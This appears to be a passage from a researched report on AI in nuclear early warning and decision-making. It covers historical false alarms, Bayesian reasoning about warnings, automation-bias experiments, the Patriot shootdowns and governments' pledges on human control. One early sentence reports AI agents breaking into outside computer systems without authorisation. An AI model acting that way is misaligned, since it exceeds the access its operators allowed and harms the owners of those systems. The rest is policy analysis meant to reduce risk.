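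In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the details still had to be settled. The White House didn't define "incident", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether the channel would cover an attack on nuclear command, or who would answer a call about one.

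A working channel would help most when the government using it wanted to tell the truth and had reason to expect to be believed. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into outside computer systems without authorisation. If a US company's agents did the same to a Chinese military network, Washington would want to explain quickly that it hadn't ordered the intrusion. The two governments could also compare information if a third party faked a missile launch.

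The channel would be less useful after a deliberate attack. In the island case, the neighbour could say it had disabled the model only to protect its ships, but it would say the same if it were planning a nuclear strike. If the invader found spyware, asking about it would reveal the discovery, and the neighbour would be reluctant to admit to spying.

Whether the two countries would use the channel is also in doubt. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* cites mistrust, competitive pressure and the absence of private companies from the talks. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend learning from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain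 something practical. A formal no-attack pledge seems further off, since White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has said the dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is the American account, while Veja, citing Chinese state media, reported a more general call from Xi to keep AI under human control. Neither commitment would prevent the misunderstandings in the island case, where people make every decision but may have false or incomplete information.

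## False alarms and added uncertainty in early warning

A warning system can mislead leaders even if nobody has tampered with it. In 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet computers reported missile attacks that weren't happening, and people recognised the mistake each time. Machine learning might make such errors rarer, but developers would have to train models to recognise a nuclear missile attack, which has never happened.

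### Training without real attacks

Developers could train a model on many real rocket plumes, because satellites have watched missile tests and space launches for decades. They also have examples of things that only look like missiles. A radar in Greenland reported an attack in 1960 after picking up echoes from the moon, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. In October 1979, a radar in Oregon mistook an object in space for a submarine-launched missile, the National Security Archive recounts elsewhere. But nobody has recorded a real nuclear missile attack, which might involve hundreds of launches at once and deliberate interference with the sensors.

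Data are even scarcer for a model meant to predict an attack before any missile is launched. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, write that there is "zero actual data" on what would reliably indicate an imminent pre-emptive strike. They think machine learning could at best detect unusual behavior by a rival. If the rival's submarines all left port on the same night, the model couldn't determine whether the rival was preparing to strike, rehearsing, or hiding them from a strike it feared.

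Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, a study for the European Leadership Network, questions the reliability of the simulated data that developers would use in place of real data. A simulation contains only what its designers thought to include. If they overlook a rare kind of reflected sunlight, the model never trains on it, and a test drawn from the same simulation won't reveal the gap. Zatsepina (2026) notes in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that governments may have kept many nuclear close calls secret, so developers may not know what their data leave out.

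A model also gives a score to inputs unlike any in its training data. Many classifiers turn an internal score z into a confidence with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Suppose a very simple launch detector gives brighter flashes higher scores, and a typical missile in its training data scores 3, which is a confidence of 95 per cent. A cloud reflection twice as bright might score 6, which is a confidence of 99.8 per cent. The cloud gets the higher confidence because confidence depends on how far a flash lies from the boundary between "launch" and "no launch", not on how closely it resembles the training examples.

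Real detectors use many more features, and developers can add a second program that flags unfamiliar inputs. But a real mass attack would also be unfamiliar, so operators couldn't use the flag to decide whether to believe the warning.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

The best-known false alarm occurred shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow where officers checked warnings from the Soviet Union's Oko satellites. The satellites watched American missile fields, and conventional software, which used no machine learning, determined whether an infrared signal was a launch. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that the Soviet Union had added the satellites to its command system only that year. The satellites could give leaders perhaps 30 minutes' warning, twice as much as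 the ground radars, which couldn't detect warheads until they rose above the horizon.

An alarm sounded, and the system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Forden and colleagues think that a satellite called Cosmos 1382, almost 32,000 kilometres up, had detected sunlight reflected off high clouds. The sun, the satellite and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had lined up so that the clouds could act like mirrors. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep ordinary reflected sunlight out of the sensors, but near the equinox that angle let in this much stronger reflection. Forden and colleagues call the cloud explanation a guess, but it is consistent with a later change in Soviet coverage. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a different angle.

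Petrov decided that the alarm was false. He believed that the United States would begin a war with a massive attack, so an attack with only five missiles made little sense to him. Physics Today adds that he distrusted the satellites and that the ground radars showed nothing unusual. The radar readings would have meant little at first, though, because real missiles would have taken some minutes to come into the radars' view.

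Forden and colleagues write that Petrov then "took no action", but in other accounts he called his superiors and insisted that the alarm was false. The system may also have sent the warnings to the General Staff automatically, since his later account suggests that General Staff officers were calling him for more information.

It is also doubtful that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war. Soviet planners had organised their forces mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate, whereas the popular story assumes that the Soviet Union would have launched on warning. At least three higher levels of command would also have assessed the alarm. If all of them had believed it, the leadership might have issued a preliminary command to prepare for retaliation, but it would probably have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching. Forden and colleagues are less certain about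 the launch arrangements in force that night.

Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that in the autumn when Petrov made his decision, some senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike under cover of NATO exercises.

The incident shows how a display can overstate what a sensor has measured, though it can't show how a learned model would behave. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* points out that the system displayed "launch" and "missile strike" to Petrov when it had detected only a flash.

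### The American false alarm of 1979

The American alarm began in the computers rather than the sensors. On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. The U.S. Space Force traces the alarm to a test of new warning software at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command. The test was meant to simulate World War III on an offline backup system, but the simulated attack reached the live displays. Newspapers blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats that version. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, the tape story is a distortion, and NORAD could not reproduce the exact failure.

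Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he wasn't on board. Staff at the warning centre contacted the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, there was some scepticism from the beginning because tensions with Moscow were low. In a well-known story, a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and told him that 2,200 missiles were on their way. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* places this during the 1979 alarm, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to another false alarm on 3 June 1980.

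Petrov's reasoning would have failed here, because he expected a real attack to be massive and the screens showed a massive attack. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI merging all the early-warning data would "almost certainly" have mistaken the simulation for a real attack. A realistic simulation produces every signal a real attack would, he says, so only someone who can look beyond the sensor data will recognise it as a simulation.

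His conclusion depends on where the AI gets its data. The radars detected nothing in 1979, so a model with a direct feed from each radar might have identified the contradiction with the main display. If all its inputs had come through the contaminated computer, it would have had no evidence of the contradiction.

### How far to believe a warning

The officers in 1979 had reason to doubt the alarm because an attack seemed unlikely. Bayes' rule shows how much difference this should make. If A is an attack and W is a warning, then

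P(A | W) = P(W | A) × P(A) / [P(W | A) × P(A) + P(W | no A) × P(no A)]

P(A) is the prior probability of an attack, before any warning arrives. P(W | no A) is the false-alarm rate. The numbers below are invented, with P(W | A) set to 1 on the assumption that the sensors never miss an attack.

Suppose that in any given hour the probability of an attack is 1 in 10 million and the probability that a sensor gives a false alarm is 1 in 10,000. Over 10 million hours, the sensor would report one real attack and about 1,000 false ones. A warning would therefore be right only about 0.1 per cent of the time, even though the sensor gives slightly less than one false alarm a year.

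A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. Both sensors would then give a false alarm in the same hour only once in 100 million hours, and a warning from both would be right about 91 per cent of the time. But if the sensors share a computer that has a 1 in 100,000 chance each hour of making both falsely report an attack, a warning from both would be right only about 1 per cent of the time. Such a fault is ten times rarer than a false alarm from a single sensor, but 1,000 times more common than two independent errors in the same hour.

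| Situation | Prior probability of attack | Probability of a false warning | Probability that the warning is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, calm period | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two independent sensors, calm period | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 91% |
| Two sensors with a shared fault, calm period | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| One sensor, crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |

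In a crisis, the prior probability of attack might rise to 1 in 1,000. A single sensor's warning would then imply a 91 per cent chance of attack, although the sensor is no more accurate than before. A second sensor would still be valuable. If the radars miss only 1 per cent of real attacks and they detected nothing, the chance of attack would fall to about 9 per cent.

Frightened leaders may misjudge the prior probability of an attack. If they believe it is 1 in 1,000 when the evidence supports only 1 in a million, they will treat a warning as 91 per cent likely to be right when the correct figure is about 1 per cent. Some Soviet leaders in 1983 might have made this kind of error if the alarm had reached them as a confirmed attack.

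A crisis can also increase the false-alarm rate. The Federation of American Scientists lists "distribution shift", in which conditions differ from those in a model's training data, among the known weaknesses of AI. During a crisis, the invader and its neighbour might both move missiles, jam radars and fly unusual patrols, activity that would be rare in data from quieter years. If the shift raised the false-alarm rate tenfold, a single sensor's warning would be right only half the time, and operators would probably not know the rate had changed.

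### When one model merges the sensors

The American system had a shared fault of this kind in June 1980. NORAD's computer regularly sent messages reporting "000" missiles launched. A faulty component replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so the messages reported first 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. Commanders called off the alert because the satellites and radars themselves showed nothing. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, traced three false warnings in two weeks to the same component. After the second, technicians installed a program to recognise the error, but it didn't immediately catch the third.

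An AI model that merges satellite and radar data is a shared component, so an ordinary software fault in it could remove the protection that independent sensors provide, just as a deliberate attack could.

Training can link the errors even when all the equipment works. If the radars always confirm the satellite detections in simulated attacks, the model may learn that a strong infrared signal is enough. It may then give little weight to a radar that detects nothing, because that combination was rare in its training data. The system would in practice rely on one of its two kinds of sensor, and sunlight on clouds could produce a high-confidence warning.

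A well-designed merged model could still be useful, because it would treat a lack of radar detections as evidence against an attack. Lin also notes that AI might help resolve conflicting signals faster. Even so, experts in Saltini's tabletop exercises wanted separate warning systems that didn't all rely on the same AI data sources. But if radars confirm an attack only 15 minutes after satellites first report it, leaders who wait for that independent check have used half of their 30 minutes.

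### Doubt about whether the model is right

The uncertainty that AI would add does not necessarily make war more likely, though critics often say it would make nuclear deterrence less stable. This uncertainty may be about whether a model is right, why it reached its output, or what an adversary's AI will do. Zatsepina starts from the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's argument that fear of escalation makes nuclear-armed states careful. James Johnson, in *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, likewise accepts that making an adversary cautious, by whatever means, may help to deter it.

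A leader who doubts a warning has good reason to wait, but waiting may mean losing missiles on the ground. Let r be the probability that the warning is right, V the value of saving those missiles by launching them early, and H the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Launching on warning seems worthwhile only if

r × V > (1 − r) × H

Suppose H is 100. A state with submarines safely at sea might put V at 5, so r would have to exceed 95 per cent for it to launch. A state that depends on missiles in known silos might put V at 20, which lowers the threshold to about 83 per cent. If a warning put r at 91 per cent for both, the first state would wait and the second would launch. Lin also argues, without using numbers, that nobody can judge the risk of AI in warning apart from the forces it serves. He notes that removing vulnerable silo-based missiles would reduce the danger from any false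 alarm, whatever its cause.

Doubt about a model can therefore prevent a war if leaders recognise the doubt and can safely wait. Trusting a model that is wrong is much more dangerous. Saltini warns that AI can make mistakes with "unwavering confidence", and Lin's main worry about the 1979 case is that AI would have given leaders false confidence. The invader's generals might telephone the radar sites if their model showed "60 per cent, unlike anything in training", but they would be less likely to do so if it showed "99.8 per cent".

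Leaders may also worry that the model will miss a real attack. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) explains that a missed attack could make a first strike more likely to succeed. Leaders who fear this may take the same risky precautions as leaders who suspect a backdoor. Johnson reports that scholars consider false alarms especially dangerous when a state lacks confidence in its ability to retaliate. Fear of missed attacks would probably be especially dangerous in such a state too.

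### Doubt about why the model reached its output

Petrov could reason about the Soviet system's report because he knew something about how the system worked. It used new satellites and had reported five missiles before any radar could confirm them. A learned model that merged the same evidence might show only a high probability of attack, which is the "black box" problem. Lin adds that machine learning finds correlations but can't explain causes on its own. A model could calculate that a flash resembled a launch without identifying sunlight on a cloud as the cause.

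Older systems weren't always easy to understand either. NORAD could not reproduce the 1979 failure, and Brown told Carter that the circuit suspected in 1980 wouldn't fail again under test. Officers could still dismiss the alarms without understanding the faults, because they could compare the computer's report with the sensors. Commanders could do the same with a false alarm from an opaque model if they could still see the separate sensor readings. Opacity is most dangerous when sensor data are merged and commanders have little time.

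Opacity could still make some leaders more cautious. Many participants in Saltini's exercises chose traditional systems over AI for warning and data analysis. But she also found that leaders were more likely to trust AI advice that matched what they already believed. A calm leader might dismiss an unexplained warning, while one who already expected war might see it as proof. Opacity would then be most dangerous in a crisis, when leaders already think war is likely. The exercises involved policy experts and others, so they can suggest how leaders might react but can't show how often.

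Opacity also makes it harder to reassure a rival after a false alarm. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and the two governments then quarrelled over the American reply. Washington could at least say that a computer had reported an attack in error. If an opaque model had raised the alarm, both governments might not have known whether it would raise another the next day.

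### Doubt about what an adversary's AI will do

A state can also be unsure how its rival uses AI. The Federation of American Scientists' workshop raised the possibility that states would assume the worst, for example that a rival had connected its warning system to an automatic launch. In the island case, a neighbour that was unsure about the invader's system and assumed this might act more carefully, by cancelling a missile test or keeping its bombers on the ground.

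This caution reduces the risk of war only if it outweighs the danger added by automation. Suppose the neighbour would make a risky move in a crisis with probability 0.1, and such a move would lead to nuclear war with probability 0.01. The overall risk is 0.001. If the invader automates its response, the second probability might rise to 0.03. The neighbour, suspecting this, might halve the chance of a risky move to 0.05, but the overall risk would still rise to 0.0015. It would have to cut that chance by more than two thirds to make war less likely than before. If the invader hasn't automated its response and the neighbour only fears that it has, the same caution reduces the risk.

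Caution also can't prevent accidents. American bomber crews started their engines in June 1980 although nobody in Washington had decided to provoke Moscow. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see such an alert and respond with their own, setting off a chain reaction. An official would not rule it out and said only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Two automated systems monitoring each other could set off such a chain reaction before either government could explain its actions.

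According to Johnson, whether fear of unintended escalation makes a state more careful depends on its relative strength and how much its adversary fears it. A state with vulnerable missiles, for instance, may feel it has to act before its rival's system does. He tentatively concludes that more automation and less human decision-making would probably increase the risk of inadvertent escalation, but he describes the debate as largely speculative.

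Zatsepina is more pessimistic. She argues that AI could misread an adversary even when it works as designed, because states have different ideas of deterrence. Russian strategists don't share the Western view that deterrence ends when force begins, so a Western model might interpret a Russian warning as the start of an attack. She says the arguments that AI could stabilise deterrence depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which rarely exist.

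She describes a plausible way for a crisis to go wrong, but human analysts with the same Western assumptions could make the same mistake. To show that AI increases the risk, she would need evidence that a model makes this mistake more often than analysts do, or that officials find a model's mistake harder to correct. She examines Russian doctrine and statements, and makes no claim about what AI Russia uses in its nuclear decisions.

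## How human judgement can be lost while a human stays in charge

People recognized the nuclear alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 as false, and several governments now promise to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions. These promises mostly concern who orders a launch, but a president could give that order personally and still depend on machines for nearly everything he knew about the attack.

### What governments have promised

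In a joint working paper submitted to a Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That October, the US Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, included a promise to keep a human "in the loop" for the same actions. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that Pentagon staff found the idea odd when he suggested it in 2021, and that it got into the review partly because they had more pressing concerns.

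The word "informing" makes these promises broad, because it could cover everyone who handles a warning before it reaches the president. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's November 2024 statement is narrower, affirming human control only over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House at the time, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't call it an agreement, since the two governments put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting. McGuire added that people often misread the American commitment as a ban on AI anywhere in NC3. He wants AI throughout the system, including in early warning, with the president alone deciding on nuclear use.

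In 2023, members of Congress introduced a bill to forbid spending federal money on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system. The defence authorisation act for 2025 sets out a softer policy, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards or the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. It includes much less about how the president reaches that decision.

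An early draft of the American-led 2023 Political Declaration on military AI included a promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control, but the published version leaves it out. Su and colleagues report that officials from states without nuclear weapons objected because they feared that insisting on human control would seem to legitimise a human decision to use nuclear weapons.

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demands human control and oversight of NC3 systems as a whole and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice. It also expresses concern about distorted decision-making, shorter response times and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. The resolution,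 which isn't legally binding, passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations.

No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, explains why several of them did not support it. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for NC3, and China gave similar reasons for abstaining. Pakistan said that the resolution overlooked risks outside NC3 and differences in how states manage and disclose their systems. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly took it up. A state that voted against the resolution therefore did not necessarily oppose human control.

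| State | Position on record | Vote in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Human in the loop for informing and executing nuclear decisions (2022); human control of the decision (2024) | Against |
| United Kingdom | Human control and involvement in informing and executing nuclear decisions (2022) | Against |
| France | The same commitment as the United Kingdom (2022) | Against |
| China | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Abstained |
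| Russia | No clear official position as of October 2025; a senior commander opposes replacing people for now | Against |
| India | People should take the decision to use nuclear weapons (October 2026) | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Endorsed a 2024 international blueprint that includes human control in nuclear decisions | Abstained |
| Israel | No clear official position as of October 2025 | Against |
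| North Korea | No clear official position as of October 2025 | Against |

Russia came closest to a pledge in a December 2024 interview with Sergei Karakaev, the commander of its land-based nuclear missile forces. Su and colleagues quote him as saying that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons is "currently impractical", because his forces haven't fully studied even the AI they are introducing for routine work. He also said such powerful weapons need constant human attention. His argument is about the present state of the technology, so Moscow could drop it if the technology improved. In separate UN talks on autonomous weapons, Russia has rejected discussion of "meaningful" human control as inappropriate.

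India's position is the newest. Its delegate told a UN committee on 19 October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The statement matches the Biden–Xi formula and doesn't mention the information used to make the decision.

95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that in December 2026, the 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, the main treaty conference of the year, had ended that May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

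### Control of the order and control of the information

A leader controls the launch decision if nothing can launch without his order, but he controls the information behind it only if he, or someone he trusts, can find out where it came from, what it leaves out and how likely it is to be wrong. The Biden–Xi statement covers the first kind of control. The 2022 promises seem to cover some of the second, but none of the governments has said which actions are "critical to informing" a decision or what a person must do to count as involved in them. Without those definitions, an officer who clicks "accept" on a machine's assessment could count as involved.

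Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, treats this loss of judgement as a harder problem than automated launch, which he says states can understand and forbid fairly easily. A retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing surveillance imagery with AI, he worries more about AI in the conventional sensors, intelligence systems and office software that feed into nuclear decisions. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, and many others connect to them. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports for a conventional operation, and a nuclear planner might then rely on the summary without knowing that AI helped write it.

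Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. That claim is hard to reconcile with STRATCOM's plan to use AI to speed up human decisions, which he quotes, or with the rule-based data fusion that the Federation of American Scientists describes. But his argument about indirect influence applies whether or not AI has entered the formal system.

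Different standards for nuclear and conventional systems add to the problem. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over conventional autonomous weapons, which Su and colleagues consider a lower bar than a human in the loop. A conventional drone or satellite may supply the data that a nuclear commander sees, so a system held to the looser standard might have selected that data before the stricter nuclear standard applies.

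Diplomats working on autonomous weapons have described in more detail what control requires. According to a UN summary of their views, people need enough information about a system's capabilities and surroundings, and must be able to exercise judgement, limit the system's tasks and interrupt it. If nuclear-armed states applied these requirements to decision support, a president who received only a merged probability of attack would probably not have enough information to meet them.

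### A warning on its way to the president

No state is known to use AI in all the places described below. But suppose a future American warning system does, and every official obeys the rules on human control.

Suppose infrared satellites detect 30 bright flashes in an hour. A model classifies 28 as fires, reflections and other clutter, and shows the duty officer the other two as probable missiles. The model is designed to discard clutter, and no officer could study every flash. But several of the discarded flashes came from the same bank of clouds as the two shown to the officer, which would have suggested sunlight as the cause. The officer confirms the two as missiles without seeing this evidence.

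At the command centre, another model merges the tracks with intelligence reports and gives a 96 per cent probability of attack. A language model drafts a summary for the officials joining the conference call. The summary mentions that the rival's submarines have left port but omits the exercise that the rival announced last week. Every sentence in it is true, and only an official who already knew about the exercise could notice the omission.

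The president's advisers have a dozen prepared options, and a program puts three at the top of the list. It ranks them by how many American missiles would survive, so all three involve launching early. As in the earlier example of a state with vulnerable silos, suppose saving the missiles is worth 20 and starting a nuclear war by mistake does 100 of harm. If the chance that the warning is right is only 0.5, launching has an expected benefit of 0.5 × 20 = 10 and an expected harm of 0.5 × 100 = 50. The program still puts launching first, because its ranking ignores the chance that the warning is false. The president can ask for other options, but he may not know that the program ranked a sensible one lower.

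The software has done all this in three minutes instead of ten. The president could use the seven minutes saved to wait for the ground radars, which may need 15 minutes to detect anything. But everyone on the call agrees, the probability is high, and the top option on the list works best if he orders it immediately. If he acts at once, the faster analysis will have led him to decide earlier, with less evidence.

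One colonel thinks the flashes look wrong. She has rarely examined raw infrared data since the model arrived, so she can't say exactly why. Her colleagues can point to 96 per cent and to the model's years of good performance. Nobody will ask her to explain herself if she agrees with the model, but to object she must persuade a roomful of senior people within a minute or two.

The president then chooses an option and sends the order, and the launch crews carry it out. Humans kept full control of the launch decision. The broader promise about informing the decision was arguably kept too, since a person was present at every stage.

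### Experiments on automation bias

The colonel's colleagues may seem too ready to trust the machine. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), an influential laboratory study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, tested how people monitor instruments with and without an automated aid. In a simulated flight task, university students tracked a target and watched a set of gauges. Both groups could see the gauges, which were always right, but only one group also had a computer that detected important changes and recommended what to do. The computer was highly reliable but made occasional mistakes.

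When the computer did not report a change, students who had the aid missed it 41 per cent of the time, while students without the aid missed only 3 per cent of the same events. Psychologists call it an omission error when someone misses an event because an aid did not report it. Following an aid's wrong recommendation is a commission error, and the students with the aid did so about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges contradicted the computer. An officer who overlooked an attack because the warning model did not report it would make an omission error, and one who confirmed the model's false alarm would make a commission error.

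Suppose that officers followed a warning model's false alarms as often as the students followed the false recommendations, 65 per cent of the time. If three officers reviewed each alarm in turn and judged independently, only 0.65³, or about 27 per cent, of the false alarms would get past all of them. But if all three relied on the same display and made the same mistake, 65 per cent would still get through, the same as with one officer. Adding officers helps much less when they share a source of information, just as adding sensors helps less when they share a computer.

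A later experiment suggests this worry is reasonable. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared people working alone with two-person crews. The crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation didn't report and to follow its wrong directions.

The percentages don't apply to nuclear officers, because the students had little training and nothing serious at stake, whereas missile-warning crews drill constantly and know what a mistake could cause. But the students' task was easier in one respect. They could check the computer against gauges that never failed, while a warning officer may have to check a model against sensors that could also be wrong.

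Professional experience doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested airline pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots also made omission and commission errors, and some later remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared. Airline pilots are more comparable to nuclear operators than students are, but they get far more practice with real flights than any officer gets with real nuclear attacks.

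*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or to an adversary. They gave an answer, saw a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied the difficulty of the task and how thoroughly the adviser was said to have been tested.

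The results depended on how much people knew about AI. Those who knew the least were slightly averse to its advice. People who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course on AI might therefore move government officials from suspicion to overconfidence.

This study comes closer to national security than the flight task, and its size and range of countries make it unlikely that the pattern is limited to Americans. But its participants were members of the public looking at pictures, with no chain of command and no danger. They also gave their own answers before they saw the advice, which a warning officer might never get to do. The experiment supports a claim about how knowledge affects trust in AI, but it doesn't show how many officers would believe a false missile warning.

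### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Better evidence about soldiers under pressure comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software tracks objects, classifies them and can recommend or carry out a launch. On 23 March, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

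The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado found that the system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado gave no valid reply to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. The system's crew believed they were under attack, and they had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but little about recognising false alarms. According to the inquiry, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed if the crew had waited.

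People decided to fire on the Tornado, but in the Navy case the people in charge had less control than they realised. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist. A commander told the crews to ready their launchers, but he didn't mean for them to fire. One battery was in automatic mode, so its launchers could fire as soon as they were ready.

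In a 2005 review of Patriot's performance, the US Defense Science Board found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. That design suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot units faced only nine ballistic missile attacks while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Friendly aircraft were so much more common than enemy missiles that even very rare errors were likely to kill someone eventually. Nuclear warning is an extreme version of the same problem because its operators have seen many harmless signals and no real attacks.

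Patriot didn't use machine learning, and a crew of a few people defending itself is very different from the nuclear chain of command. No lieutenant at a radar screen can launch an American nuclear missile on his own judgement, and senior officials first compare data from several kinds of sensor. The case is most relevant to the early stages of a warning, when a small team has to classify a signal quickly. The later stages would offer some protection if senior officials still had independent evidence to consult. The case also shows that trained professionals can defer to automation when lives are at stake, which the laboratory studies couldn't establish.

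### How faster war leaves less time to think

Vaddi argues that AI could analyse an attack a few minutes sooner, giving a president more time to decide whether to strike back or ride it out. Shanahan accepts that AI could improve warning but thinks the danger of speeding up nuclear decisions probably outweighs the benefits.

Both can be right, depending on the deadline. In an invented example, a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, detecting and assessing it takes 12, and sending and carrying out a launch order takes 8, which leaves the president 10 minutes to think. If AI cut detection and assessment to 6 minutes, the president would have 16, which is why a warning staff might want it.

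Now suppose that the rival acquires fast, AI-guided conventional weapons that could destroy the command centre or the missile launchers 12 minutes after being fired. Assessment and transmission together take 14 minutes even with the improved software, so the president has no time to decide. He could accept the loss and rely on weapons that would survive, such as submarines. Otherwise he would have to shorten the process before a war began, either by preparing to launch at the first warning or by giving local commanders permission to fire. The first option might reduce human judgement to approving what a computer reported, and the second would move it from the president to an officer with less information.

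A conventional war could create this pressure without any nuclear threat. If both sides used AI to choose targets and attack within minutes, a commander who waited for human analysis might lose radars, aircraft and communications that his nuclear forces also needed. Su and colleagues note that Ukraine's AI-guided drones damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but the attacks show that a conventional campaign can damage parts of a nuclear force.

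India and Pakistan are so close together that they already have little time to assess an attack. In May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at targets in Pakistan, including an air base near its nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Nobody can hold a useful discussion in that time. Su and colleagues think Pakistan has an incentive to use AI to respond faster, but they offer no evidence that it has decided to do so.

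Pakistan didn't use nuclear weapons, so a short warning doesn't force a government to launch. The adviser's statement may also have served a political purpose, since it portrayed the Indian attack as reckless. And it isn't clear that AI, however fast, could tell a nuclear BrahMos from a conventional one, because radar may not be able to detect which type of warhead a missile carries.

Some states may be moving towards quicker responses. The United States says that China may be adopting launch on warning, and a retired Chinese missile officer has put his country's reaction time at "within a few minutes". India has explored buying a long-range warning radar from Russia. Su and colleagues find no direct link between these efforts and AI. The concern is that if such states later add AI, a launch-on-warning policy would leave little time for anyone to question the AI.

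Delegation can also happen after a president has made a decision. Vaddi describes a possible future in which the president approves a general plan to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons then find and attack the individual targets. He says no US nuclear delivery system works this way today. McGuire thinks AI might make many decisions once nuclear weapons were in use, but not the first one. The 2022 posture review sets a stricter standard by promising a human in the loop for ending nuclear use as well as starting it. A president who wanted to stop would need to know which attacks his forces had begun and have a way to recall them.

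### Losing the skill to disagree

People can check a machine only if they know how to do the work themselves. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation often removes the routine tasks that keep up operators' skills, yet operators must still take over when something unusual happens, which requires more skill than they needed before.

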